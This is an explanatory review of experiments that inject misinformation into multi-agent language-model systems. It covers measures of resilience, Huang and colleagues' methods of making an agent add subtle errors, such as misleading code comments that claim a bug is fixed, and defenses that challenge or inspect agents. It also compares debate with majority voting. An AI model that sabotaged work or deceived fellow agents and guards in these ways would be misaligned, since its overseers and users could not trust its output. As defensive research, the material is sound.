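# Measuring how well multi-agent language-model systems withstand injected misinformation

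## How an injected-misinformation experiment works

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models, called agents, that split a task and exchange messages until one agent writes the answer or the agents vote on one. Each agent has a role, a set of instructions and a channel to the others. Developers build these systems for programming, web navigation and office work, partly because they hope several agents will catch mistakes that a single one would miss.

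Suppose a system of three agents, a researcher, a checker and a writer, is asked when a certain bridge opened. The researcher looks through documents and sends the checker a note with the year. The checker compares the note with the documents and either approves it or sends it back. The writer turns the approved note into an answer. If the researcher's year is wrong, the checker may notice, but it may also approve the note, and then the writer receives a wrong year that a second agent has approved.

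Researchers deliberately plant a false claim or an error in the system (an injection) and measure how much worse the system does. The property they want to measure is usually called resilience, though its definition varies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, defines it generally as the ability to withstand disruptions, adapt to them and recover from them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) narrows it to recovery from errors and measures it by the fall in the final score. However, the score can stay high either because the agents accepted the false claim and later dropped it, or because they never accepted it and so had nothing to recover from.

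### From the clean run to the damaged one

Experimenters start with tasks whose right answers they already know, so that they can count errors. Huang and colleagues used 164 Python programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) created tasks with known answers by adapting 120 stories in which an object moves from place to place while five characters each see only some of the moves. The characters' combined observations are enough to determine the object's last location, so a group that gets it wrong had the information it needed.

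Experimenters next run a clean baseline, in which the same system does the same tasks with nothing injected. Agents make plenty of mistakes on their own, and the baseline lets experimenters subtract them. This works only if everything else stays the same. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the clean messages through the same interception software as the damaged ones, but set it to forward them unchanged. Yan and colleagues ran every story twice and changed only what one agent knew and reported.

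A false passage also makes the prompt longer and gives the model extra material, either of which might do harm by itself. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on single agents with empty filler text, unrelated Wikipedia passages and false passages about a different question. These changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, except in one case where the change was 19 points. False passages about the question itself lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, so most of the harm seems to come from the falsehood.

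The experimenters then inject the misinformation, and they should check that it arrived. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with a fault (a run is one complete execution of the system on one task). In 318 of them, the system stopped before it reached the message that was due to carry the fault, so they sensibly left those runs out.

The agents then exchange messages for a limited number of rounds. In Becker and colleagues' debates, three agents spoke in a fixed order and voted after the third turn, with up to two more turns to break a tie. Yan and colleagues collected a private vote from every agent before any testimony, after the testimony, and after each of three public rounds. The intermediate votes show when a group went wrong, which the final answer alone does not.

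Studies also differ in how they score answers. Becker and colleagues' scoring program counts an unreadable or ambiguous answer as wrong. Some of Zhou and colleagues' tasks also require that the evidence behind the answer reached the agent that decided, and one run failed for this reason even though its answer matched the key. "Accuracy" therefore means slightly different things in different studies, and comparisons of raw scores between them need care.

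### Where the falsehood comes from

Some experiments use an agent instructed to deceive. In Yan and colleagues' stories, the deceiver knows an object's true location and tries to keep the group from working it out, for instance by inventing an extra move of the object. Huang and colleagues use a language model to rewrite an agent's role so that the agent keeps doing its job but adds errors that are hard to spot.

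Other experiments give a false passage to an honest agent. This misinformed agent is not trying to promote the claim, so it may ignore it. In the debates of Becker and colleagues, the misinformed agent stated the intended wrong answer in its first turn only 30–64% of the time, even though two other language models had screened the passages for their power to mislead. A deceptive agent that keeps to its story states the false claim every time. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions and tracked how far it spread.

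Finally, the sender may write a correct message that doesn't reach the receiver intact or on time. Zhou and colleagues dropped, delayed, truncated and corrupted messages between a planner, a worker, a verifier and a deciding agent. Truncation is especially hard to notice because a message that has lost some of its evidence can still look normal. Among failures with complete detection records, 76.2% of those from truncated messages gave no immediate sign of trouble.

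These categories can overlap. Huang and colleagues also use a program that intercepts one agent's messages and, by default, replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in each with wrong ones. The agent didn't make these errors, but to the other agents it looks exactly like one that did, so the term "faulty agent" covers both of their methods.

How well a defense can work depends on the source of the falsehood. Software that looks for signs of deceptive intent will miss a misinformed agent, which has no such intent. Asking for the message again may correct an error introduced in transit, but a deceptive agent will repeat the lie.

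### The measures

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, in percentage points:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under injection

Dividing by the starting point gives the relative version:

relative drop = (clean accuracy − accuracy under injection) ÷ clean accuracy

Yan and colleagues report that in systems built on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, a majority of the agents other than the deceiver found the true location in 72.50% of honest runs and 14.17% of deceptive ones. This is a drop of 58.33 percentage points, or about 80% in relative terms.

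Zhou and colleagues use a related measure, the clean-conditional loss, which is the share of faulted runs that failed among those whose clean counterpart succeeded. It differs from the relative drop in accuracy when an injection also turns some wrong answers into right ones. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a system solves 80 of 100 tasks when clean, and that under injection it loses 25 of those and gains 5 others. Accuracy falls to 60%, so the relative drop is 25%, but the clean-conditional loss is 25 out of 80, or 31%. Such a gain occurred in one programming dialogue of Huang and colleagues, where a planted bug led the other agent to ask for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older bug that nobody had mentioned.

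For defenses, the usual figure is the share of the drop that the defense restores:

recovered loss = (defended accuracy − attacked accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy)

The best-known recovery rate is 96.4%, reported by Huang and colleagues. A three-agent programming system solved 76.2% of its problems without interference, 43.3% with one agent's role rewritten, and 75.0% once the agents had instructions to challenge each other (the Challenger) and an extra agent inspected their messages (the Inspector). These two defenses therefore recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 percentage points lost. When errors were instead inserted directly into the messages, the same defenses recovered 93.2% of the loss.

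Recovered loss is informative only alongside the clean score and the size of the drop. A defense can change the clean score too. The Challenger alone lowered it from 76.2% to 74.6%. The ratio also becomes erratic when the drop is small. On 164 problems, a two-point drop is about three problems, so recovering one or two of them would give a recovered loss of a third or two thirds. The value is negative if the defended system does worse than the undefended one.

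None of these figures describes what happened inside the group. For that there is the adoption share:

S(t) = number of agents that have adopted the claim at round t ÷ number of agents

Xie and colleagues count an agent as having adopted a claim when its message implies the claim or its conclusion would not hold without it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count, so a keyword search is not enough to detect adoption in free text. They average over tasks or repeated runs to get a curve. A study also has to state whether it counts the injected agent, because in a group of four, one deceiver that never drops the claim keeps S(t) at 25% or more. Yan and colleagues leave the deceiver out.

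Becker and colleagues define "adoption rate" as the probability that an uninformed agent that disagreed with another agent at one turn holds that agent's answer at the next. Despite its name, the rate measures how persuasive a disagreement is rather than how widely a claim spreads. A claim can spread widely at a low rate if there are enough disagreements.

Attack success rate comes in two forms that readers easily confuse:

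attack success per agent = agents that end as the attacker intended, summed over all runs ÷ all agents in all runs

attack success per run = runs that end as the attacker intended ÷ all runs

Xie and colleagues count the runs in which the injected error survives into the final product. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) count every agent whose behavior is malicious or incorrect. Their attack success rate therefore includes ordinary mistakes, such as a slip in arithmetic, and would probably be above zero even without an attack.

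The last measure is about time. Write t₀ for the round of the injection and θ for some low level of adoption, say 20%:

rounds to recovery = the smallest r for which S(t₀ + r) and every later value of S(t) lie below θ

The condition on later values matters because a group can recover only temporarily. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied groups of agents that either escalate or dismiss security alerts, including a minority of adversaries that always dismiss them. They call a group captured when at least 75% of the honest agents choose dismissal for three rounds in a row. After the experimenters removed the adversaries, all four groups left the captured state but later returned to it. A measure based only on the first good round would have counted four recoveries. Groups that never recover have no r, so researchers have to state how they count them.

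*MTTR-A* (2025) measures recovery in seconds instead, with a median of 6.21 over 200 runs. Recovery times are hard to compare between systems because they depend on the speed of the model and the hardware. Timing also starts when the problem is detected, so the figure excludes the time before anyone or anything noticed the error.

### When adoption and accuracy disagree

All numbers in this example are invented. A system answers 80% of its questions correctly without injected misinformation, 60% with it, and 72% with both the misinformation and a defense. The accuracy drop is 20 points, the relative drop is 25%, and the defense restores 12 of the 20 points, so the recovered loss is 60%.

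Two undefended systems each have the researcher, checker and writer from the bridge example plus a second researcher. Both score 80% when no misinformation is injected. In system A, the false claim enters through a researcher. Every agent except the checker soon believes it, but the checker's objections persuade the others to reject it before the writer answers. In system B, the claim is in a document that only the writer reads, and the writer sends nothing back to the other agents, so they never see it. System B gets the answer wrong in the half of the tasks where the claim affects the answer.

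| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption share, rounds 1 to 4 | 25%, 75%, 50%, 0% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| Peak adoption | 75% | 25% |
| Accuracy under injection | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy drop | 0 points | 40 points |
| Attack success per run | 0% | 50% |
| Rounds to recovery (θ = 20%) | 3 | never |

Peak adoption is three times as high in system A as in system B, yet system A loses no accuracy while system B loses half of its correct answers. The two measures disagree partly because adoption is taken at its peak. Adoption in the last round would rank the systems the same way as accuracy does. The rest of the disagreement comes from counting all agents equally when only one of them writes the answer.

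Majority voting doesn't always protect a group from misinformation. In the *INFA-GUARD* experiments, Zhou and colleagues tried the Challenger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with agents running on GPT-4o-mini. After three rounds, attack success per agent had fallen from 18.0% to 14.2%, but majority-vote accuracy had also fallen, from 81.7% to 71.7%.

The totals suggest that group errors could rise even as agent errors fell because the wrong agents were spread over more groups. Without the defense, 18.0% of agents and 18.3% of groups were wrong, roughly as expected if every agent in the failing groups was wrong. With the defense, 14.2% of agents and 28.3% of groups were wrong, which would fit groups that failed with only about half of their agents wrong.

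### Tasks, attackers and runs

Even with a well-chosen measure, the results may not apply beyond the experiment, partly because most of the tasks are short, such as answering a quiz question, writing a single function or translating a sentence. A group of agents that resists a false fact for three rounds might do worse on a project with hundreds of messages, where later work builds on the error, or it might do better because the agents have more time to notice the error.

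Experiments also differ in the strength of the attacker. A fixed attacker prepares its claim in advance and does not respond to the defense, while an adaptive attacker watches the defended system and revises its attempts. Xie and colleagues state that they leave out adaptive attacks to isolate how ordinary collaboration amplifies small errors. This is reasonable for studying amplification but gives weaker grounds for trusting a defense.

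The remaining doubt is about the number of runs, since language models can answer the same prompt differently each time and repeating an experiment is expensive. Becker and colleagues ran their three-agent debates three times with one or three misinformed agents, but only once with none or two. Small gaps between defenses are hard to interpret without a confidence interval (a range that allows for chance variation). On a single pass through 50 arithmetic questions, a four-percentage-point lead amounts to two more correct answers.

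## Accuracy lost when one agent makes errors

In experiments presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty at a time in six existing multi-agent systems and measured how far the scores fell. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since superseded, so current systems would probably score quite differently. The paper also makes two more general claims, that a hierarchical structure resists errors best and that two simple defenses can recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

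### Six systems, two kinds of interference

The six systems represent three communication structures. In a linear structure, each agent passes messages only to the next. MetaGPT uses this structure, with five agents modeled on the staff of a software company. Self-collaboration also uses it, with an analyst who briefs a coder and a coder who hands over to a tester.

In a flat structure, the agents all reply to each other. Camel has a "user" agent that gives instructions and an "assistant" agent that carries them out. SPP has a single model play two to five characters who discuss the problem. A hierarchical structure mixes one-way and mutual messages. In MAD (Multi-Agent Debate), two debaters argue before a judge, and AgentVerse recruits four agents, including a solver and a critic.

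Four of the systems did all four tasks: programming problems (HumanEval), trick arithmetic (CIAR), translation from Chinese (CommonMT) and comparison of chatbot answers (FairEval). Self-collaboration and SPP only wrote code. The faulty agent was always one that worked directly on the task, such as a coder, solver or debater, and the other agents were not told it was faulty.

The first method, AutoTransform, uses a language model to rewrite an agent's role description. The model identifies the agent's purpose, lists ways it could go wrong unnoticed, and writes a new description that includes them. The errors have to be subtle because, according to the prompt, guards will be reading the agent's output. One tactic, adding a misleading comment to the code, worked on all six systems. In Huang and colleagues' example, the other agents spotted a bug when the code had no comments, but let it through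 when a comment described it as already fixed.

AutoTransform can't guarantee that errors appear. The faulty agents sometimes lost track of their hidden purpose in long conversations and started fixing mistakes when other agents asked them to. AutoInject avoids this by leaving the agent alone and altering its messages. It has two settings:

P_m = the probability that AutoInject alters a given message from the agent

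P_e = the share of lines or sentences it replaces in an altered message

By default, P_m = 1.0 and P_e = 0.2, so AutoInject alters every message the chosen agent sends. A language model writes each replacement line. For code, the model is told to write a bug that gives wrong results, and for the chatbot comparisons it is told to reverse the sentence's meaning.

GPT-3.5 did the rewriting for both methods, even when the agents ran on GPT-4o, which kept that part of the attack constant. But under AutoTransform the faulty agent runs on the same model as the other agents, so a better model is also better at sabotage. AutoInject did more damage than AutoTransform to systems running on GPT-3.5, but less to those running on GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better at following instructions, including the instruction to make errors that nobody notices. Comparing the two models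 under AutoTransform therefore doesn't show how well each would withstand the same attack.

### The drops by structure and by task

Averaged over both models and both methods, accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to whether agents see alternative answers. The judge in a debate reads two answers to the same problem, so it can compare a bad answer with another one, whereas a tester at the end of a linear system sees only what the coder sent.

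The average drop was 22.6 points for code, 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for comparing chatbot answers and 4.7 for translation. The paper's explanation is that code and arithmetic demand rigor, so one small mistake ruins the result, while a translation can still be good with an odd phrase in it. That is surely part of the reason, but the four metrics also respond differently to errors, which probably makes the last two tasks look more resilient than they are.

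The translation score comes from BLEURT, a program that rates how close each translation is to a human reference, and is not an accuracy. Huang and colleagues treat the scale as running from 0 to 100. With nothing injected, systems on GPT-3.5 averaged 69.1 and systems on GPT-4o averaged 70.8. The same change of model raised scores by about 17 points on code and 30 on arithmetic. Because it raised the translation score by less than two points, a drop of 4.7 in that score may be a serious deterioration.

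A different problem with the chatbot comparisons is that a system can be right by accident. There are only three possible answers (the first chatbot wins, the second wins, or they tie), and systems using GPT-3.5 matched the human label about 45% of the time. Suppose an injection made such a system switch every answer to one of the other two at random. Out of 100 answers, all 45 correct ones would become wrong, but about half of the 55 wrong ones would become right, so accuracy would fall by only 17 or 18 points. Code lacks this offset because random changes almost never make a broken program work.

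Arithmetic started from a lower clean accuracy, about 30% on GPT-3.5 and 60% on GPT-4o, so its 9.9-point loss is more than a fifth of the starting score. Code lost a little under a third of its starting score. Code is still the most fragile task, but by less than the raw point losses suggest.

### More bad messages, or worse ones

Because AutoInject has adjustable settings, Huang and colleagues could vary how often the agent's messages were wrong separately from how wrong they were. They did this for code only, with all six systems on GPT-3.5. The clean average was 64.7%, and these are the drops from it, in percentage points:

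| Setting varied | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_m, with P_e at 0.2 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 17.2 |
| P_e, with P_m at 0.2 | 4.2 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| P_e, with P_m at 1.0 | 25.6 | 34.9 | 42.0 |

They conclude that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of errors in each. The first two rows test this fairly because, in each column, AutoInject replaces the same share of all the agent's lines in both rows (4%, 8% and then 12%). At 8%, it makes no difference whether the errors are spread over more messages or packed into fewer. The conclusion depends on the last column, where spreading them out lowers accuracy by about six points more.

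The second row improves slightly at the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that when a message contains very many errors, they are obvious enough that the other agents ask for a correction. This is plausible, but the improvement comes from three systems, MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD, which solved seven, four and four more problems out of 164. Self-collaboration also accounts for about two thirds of the earlier change in that row's average, falling from 68.3% to 39.0% when P_e went from 0.2 to 0.4, while Camel improved marginally.

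The drop in accuracy also depended on the type of error. AutoInject can insert syntactic errors, such as a missing colon, or semantic errors, where the code runs but gives the wrong result. Syntactic errors lowered accuracy by 17.0 points on average, and semantic errors by 25.6. (One table in the paper lists an average of 48.44, but the six scores behind it average 39.15; the drop given here uses the corrected figure.) Semantic errors probably lowered accuracy more because a loop that starts at 1 when it should start at 0 looks normal, while code with a syntax error looks unlike the code that models saw in training.

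The tools around the agents can limit how much accuracy a system loses. Self-collaboration runs its code through a compiler, which automatically rejects errors such as a missing colon, and it lost 0.6 points to syntactic errors compared with 35.3 to semantic ones. However, SPP and AgentVerse both did worse with syntactic errors than with semantic ones.

### When injected errors raise the score

Huang and colleagues list 11 cases in which a system scored higher with a faulty agent than without one. That is about one in seven of the 72 comparisons, which covered 18 combinations of system and task, each with two models and two methods of introducing errors. Ten of the 11 cases involved AutoInject. The largest gain was 12.1%, for MAD using GPT-3.5 to compare chatbot answers.

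They offer two explanations. One is the double check described earlier, where a planted bug in a Camel dialogue led to a revision that also fixed an older bug. The other is that agents running on the same model tend to agree too quickly or repeat the same exchanges, and an obvious error can interrupt this. Both are reasonable guesses, but the evidence for the double check is a single dialogue. It is also unclear how the double check would work at the default setting, where AutoInject alters every message from the agent and should therefore corrupt the corrected version too.

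Some of the gains could come from chance and scoring rather than from either mechanism. Nine of the 11 occurred in translation, where the score barely moves, and in the chatbot comparisons, where a changed answer has a fair chance of being right. FairEval has 80 items, so one changed label moves the score by 1.25 points.

The accuracy drop subtracts gains from losses, so it is negative whenever the gains are larger, even if the injection ruined many correct answers. A negative drop therefore doesn't mean that the system resisted the misinformation especially well. The clean-conditional loss would show how many correct answers were lost.

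Because gains offset losses in the averages, they also affect the ranking of structures. Eight of the 11 gains come from MAD and AgentVerse, the two hierarchical systems, and the other three from Camel. Some of the hierarchical structure's 5.5 points may therefore reflect lucky improvements as well as any real ability to withstand errors.

### How firm is the ranking of structures?

The conference abstract gives the hierarchical structure's drop in accuracy as 5.5 percentage points, averaged over both models. The paper's conclusion gives relative drops for GPT-3.5 only, 12.1% under one injection method and 9.2% under the other. These percentages are calculated from the hierarchical systems' average score of 53.00 without injected errors, which fell by 6.43 points under the first method and 4.88 under the second. A preprint's abstract gives 9.2% for the hierarchical structure, against 26.0%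 and 31.2% for the other two. Anyone quoting a figure from this paper needs to say whether it is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points, and which models it covers.

A more serious problem is that code, the most fragile task, seems to count for more in the linear and flat averages than in the hierarchical one. The published figures are consistent with counting each combination of system and task once. The linear average would then include four results from MetaGPT, one for each task, and a fifth from Self-collaboration, which only did code. Code therefore makes up two of the five results, or 40%, and the flat average has the same split. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, so code makes up only two of their eight results, or 25%.

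It is possible to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that all six systems were equally resilient and each lost exactly the average amount on every task, which is 22.6 points on code and about 6.7 on each of the others. Then:

linear or flat average = 0.40 × 22.6 + 0.60 × 6.7 ≈ 13.1

hierarchical average = 0.25 × 22.6 + 0.75 × 6.7 ≈ 10.7

Because of the weighting, the hierarchical structure would score 2.4 points higher even if it had no real advantage. The weighting could therefore explain about half of its reported 5.0-point lead over the flat structure. Most of its 18.2-point lead over the linear structure remains after accounting for the weighting.

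Code is the one task that all six systems did, so it allows a comparison without this problem. Huang and colleagues state that the order of the structures is the same for both models and both methods. That refers to averages over all the tasks. The drops on code alone, worked out from scores in their appendix, look like this:

| Drop on code, in points | Linear | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
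| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 23.2 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 29.3 | 31.7 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 54.7 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 43.9 | 14.3 | 6.4 |

Only the last row matches the published order. The flat systems did slightly better than the hierarchical ones under AutoTransform with both models, and they did worst in the second row. These drops average 21.9 points, while the headline figure for code is 22.6, so they may come from a slightly different set of runs. Gaps of one or two points shouldn't carry much weight either way. The linear systems' result on GPT-4o does stand out, because they lost more than half of their correct programs.

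With two systems per structure, a single unusual one can also decide the result. Under AutoInject on GPT-3.5, MetaGPT (linear) and AgentVerse (hierarchical) both lost 23.2 points on code, though AgentVerse started from a higher score, so its relative loss was smaller (32% against 46%). MAD, the other hierarchical system, lost only 8.5 points, which is the main reason the hierarchical average looks good in that row. There is even less evidence for the other three tasks, where MetaGPT is the only linear system and Camel the only flat one.

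MAD differs from the linear systems in redundancy as well as structure. Its two debaters work on the same problem and only one is faulty, so the judge can always choose the other's answer. In Self-collaboration, the faulty agent is the only coder. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of having a judge from the benefit of having a second agent do the same work. A linear system with two coders might do much better, and a hierarchical one with a single worker might do much worse.

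An obvious worry about any hierarchy is that the agent at the top may be faulty. Huang and colleagues compared faulty managers with faulty workers, but they did so in Camel and MetaGPT, which they don't classify as hierarchical, so the comparison doesn't test this case directly. In Camel, accuracy on code fell to 25.3% with a faulty user agent and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, it fell to 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. They infer that errors by higher-level agents do more harm.

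These numbers are also in some doubt. Huang and colleagues describe all four as results of AutoTransform, but the two worker scores are identical to those they list for AutoInject in the error-rate experiments. Judging by the linear average and Self-collaboration's contribution to it, MetaGPT's score under AutoTransform should be about 36.6%. If so, the comparison mixes the two methods, and the gap between manager and coder in MetaGPT is closer to 15 points than 5. The direction of the finding would stay the same, but its size is uncertain.

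The authors acknowledge that each system came with its own prompts and role descriptions, so differences between structures are mixed with differences in how the developers wrote them. They hoped that using two systems per structure would partly average this out. They report no repeated runs or margins of error. They ran the models at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely next word every time, which reduces chance variation but doesn't reliably eliminate it. In a follow-up on a LLaMA model, the flat and linear structures swapped ranks under AutoInject.

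The safest conclusion is that linear systems whose only worker was faulty did badly, and that hierarchical systems were never the worst group on code. Whether hierarchical systems withstand errors better than flat ones is much less certain, and other studies rank the structures differently. Huang and colleagues nevertheless recommend hierarchical designs in general. One alternative is to design a structure for each task instead of looking for a single best one. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model to predict how resilient a system will be, then use its predictions to train a second model that designs the structures.

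Longer conversations didn't clearly help. In Camel, dialogues with injected errors lasted 8.89 rounds on average when the final code passed and 11.57 when it failed. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that extra rounds don't help a group recover. But harder problems may simply take longer and fail more often. Fixing the number of rounds in advance would be a better test.

### The 96.4% recovery

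Huang and colleagues tested the Challenger and the Inspector on code with Self-collaboration and Camel, which they chose as examples of the two weaker structures. Against Self-collaboration's clean score of 76.2%, the scores under injection were as follows, with the recovered loss in brackets:

| Self-collaboration on code | No defense | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTransform | 43.3% | 70.7% (83.3%) | 74.4% (94.5%) | 75.0% (96.4%) |
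| AutoInject | 40.9% | 72.0% (88.1%) | 67.7% (75.9%) | 73.8% (93.2%) |

The clean system solved 125 of the 164 problems, the system with a rewritten coder solved 71, and the defended one solved 123. The defenses recovered 52 of the 54 problems lost to the injection. Under AutoInject, they recovered 54 of 58. These effects are large enough that a few problems more or less would not change the overall picture.

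The case for using both defenses together is weaker. Against AutoTransform, the Inspector alone recovered 94.5% of the loss, and adding the Challenger raised the score from 74.4% to 75.0%, or one more problem solved. Against AutoInject, the combination solved three more problems than the Challenger, which was the better single defense there. Huang and colleagues sensibly decline to say which defense suits which kind of error.

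The 96.4% recovery was measured with one system, one task, one model and one way of producing errors. In the summary for lay readers, Huang and colleagues write that the safeguards recovered "up to 96% of the lost performance", without mentioning these conditions. Recovery also varied widely between systems. On Camel, AutoInject cut accuracy on code from 62.2% to 29.3%. The Challenger alone brought it back to 40.2% and the Inspector alone to 44.2%, recovering 33% and 45% of the loss. On Self-collaboration, the same two defenses recovered 88% and 76% of the loss from the same kind of interference.

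The defenses' prompts also warn of the attack, while the undefended agents get no warning. The Challenger's prompt tells each agent that a "vicious agent" is taking part and will deliberately produce wrong results, and the Inspector's prompt warns that there may be several. Some of the recovery may therefore come from knowing that an attack is under way, which the operators of a real system usually would not know.

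In clean runs, Self-collaboration solved fewer problems with the Challenger than without it, possibly because the Challenger's warning is false in those runs. But the difference was only two or three problems, and the Challenger left Camel's clean score unchanged at 62.2%. The Inspector lowered Camel's clean score by 1.2 points, or two problems.

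## Debate compared with equally misinformed independent answers

The experiments of Huang and colleagues left open whether discussion protects a group or whether having a second answer is enough. To separate the two, Becker and colleagues match every debate in which some agents have read a false passage with a majority vote over three independent answers, the same number of them misinformed as in the debate. If the debate scores no higher than the vote, the discussion did not help.

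### The false passages

The questions come from three existing tests. In WinoGrande, the model fills a blank in an everyday sentence with one of two options. In ETHICS, it judges whether most people would find an action ethical. Complex Web Questions (CWQ) contains factual questions that take several steps to answer, and the model answers in its own words. For each of 1,142 questions, the language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote a false statement and then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumor, hoax and satire. The resulting 10,278 passages make up the MINT (Misinformation INTents) dataset.

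Many of the passages are not very misleading. For example, one question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). The false fact describes a cultural exchange between Vietnam and the country with code 856, which supposedly confuses travelers about the two codes. It never names a wrong country, so an agent that knows the answer has little reason to change it.

Becker and colleagues therefore had two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash, judge whether each passage contradicts the right answer and supports a wrong one. The debates used only questions whose passage passed both judges: 98 from CWQ, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande. For WinoGrande, the judges only had to agree that the passage supports the wrong option, because the dataset's sentences describe invented situations, which a passage can hardly contradict.

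The single-agent tests mentioned earlier covered all the passages and ran on Llama, GLM and GPT-OSS. In these tests, a false passage lowered accuracy by 12–43 percentage points. True passages that supported the right answer raised it by 18–20 points on CWQ, 3–12 on WinoGrande and 0–5 on ETHICS. Accuracy was 20–44 points higher with a true passage than with a false one. The agents apparently rely on relevant passages whether or not they are true.

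The style of a passage had much less effect, changing the odds of an error by no more than about a third, so the debates use only the plain false facts. The judges' selection had a large effect. On ETHICS, the passages that passed lowered a single agent's score by 57–81 points, compared with 27–43 for all passages.

### Voting without discussion

For a debate with one misinformed agent, the exposure-matched baseline works like this:

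1. The experimenters put the question to the same model three times, separately, with the debate's task instruction.
2. They add the false passage to one of the three prompts.
3. They take the answer that at least two of the three agree on. If there is no majority, the first answer counts.
4. They subtract the accuracy of this vote from the accuracy of the debate on the same questions.

In short:

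debate effect = accuracy of the debate with k misinformed agents − accuracy of the vote with k misinformed answers

An invented example shows why a majority vote is hard to beat. Suppose that agents that haven't read the false passages all give identical answers and get 90 of 100 questions right, while agents that have read them all give identical answers and get only 30 right. If one of three agents is misinformed, the other two outvote it and the group scores 90, but the misinformed agent is never corrected and still gets 70 questions wrong. If two are misinformed, the group scores 30.

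The real votes came close to this pattern. With Llama on ETHICS, nearly all of the drop in the majority's accuracy came with the second misinformed answer. The majority was right 89.5% of the time with no misinformed answers, 87.7% with one, 35.1% with two and 32.2% with three.

Becker and colleagues use "dilution" to mean the protection a group gets from outnumbering a misinformed agent. Correction would mean that the misinformed agent drops its false answer because of what the others say. A group with one misinformed agent can look resilient through dilution alone, and comparing the group with a single misinformed agent hides this. On ETHICS, Llama's debates with one misinformed agent, decided by vote, were right 80.7% of the time. A single misinformed answer was right 32.6% of the time, so comparing these figures would credit debate with a gain of 48 points. But a vote among independent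 answers, one of them misinformed, was right 87.7% of the time, so debate lowered accuracy by 7 points.

Theory also supports majority voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that the chance of a majority picking the right answer approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, provided that the right answer is even slightly more likely than each alternative and the voters err independently. Copies of one model, however, tend to miss the same questions. In Becker and colleagues' clean runs, a vote of three changed accuracy by at most 4 points compared with a single answer. Averaging out ordinary mistakes therefore contributes little to the vote's advantage in these experiments, which comes mainly from outvoting the misinformed answer.

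The match between debate and vote isn't perfect, and the rule for questions without a majority matters a lot on CWQ. Agents phrase their answers freely on that dataset, so 23–58% of the questions had no two identically worded answers, and the first answer became the vote's result. Counting those questions as wrong would have made debate with one misinformed agent appear to beat the vote by 10–16 points. Using the first answer seems fairer, since two answers can mean the same thing in different words. A vote that recognized rewordings would probably do better still, and agents in a debate already have that advantage because they choose from a list of proposed answers.

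The debates also put the passage in the misinformed agent's role description, whereas the baseline puts it after the question. Becker and colleagues report no independent answers with the passage in the role description, so some of the difference between debate and vote may come from its placement. Running the baseline with the passage there would test this with little extra work.

### One misinformed agent, then two or three

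The debates end in either voting or consensus. Under voting, the agents vote anonymously on their final answers. Under consensus, the group's answer is the last speaker's answer in the final turn, even if other agents disagree. This table gives the debate effect under voting, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean debate did better than the vote without discussion.

| Misinformed agents | None | One | Two | Three |
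|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, CWQ | −2 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Llama, ETHICS | +1 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| Llama, WinoGrande | −2 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| GLM, CWQ | +2 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| GLM, ETHICS | −1 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| GLM, WinoGrande | +3 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| GPT-OSS, CWQ | +2 | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| GPT-OSS, ETHICS | +2 | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| GPT-OSS, WinoGrande | +4 | −6 | +12 | +10 |

Discussion made almost no difference when no agent was misinformed. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarizes two competing models of debate. In one, discussion can beat voting under certain conditions. In the other, discussion among similar agents does not change expected accuracy. The first column fits the second model. But an agent that has read a false passage is no longer similar to the others, so that model makes no clear prediction for the remaining columns.

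With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, but it is less certain whether it was worse. On ETHICS it scored lower with all three models, but after a correction for testing 72 effects at once, only two of the deficits under voting remain significant (GPT-OSS on ETHICS and Llama on WinoGrande). Under consensus, the deficits on ETHICS were 15–20 points, and all three remain significant after the correction. Debate also used 10,000–50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question, compared with 900–4,800 for the vote. These results give no reason to choose debate over the vote for a group that expects at most one misinformed member in three.

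With two or three misinformed agents, debate usually did better than equally misinformed independent answers. The largest gain under voting was 24 points, for GLM on ETHICS. The largest under consensus was 29 points, for GLM on CWQ with two misinformed agents. That result comes from one run of 98 questions, but GLM also gained 27 points on CWQ and 28 on ETHICS under consensus with three misinformed agents, where there were three runs.

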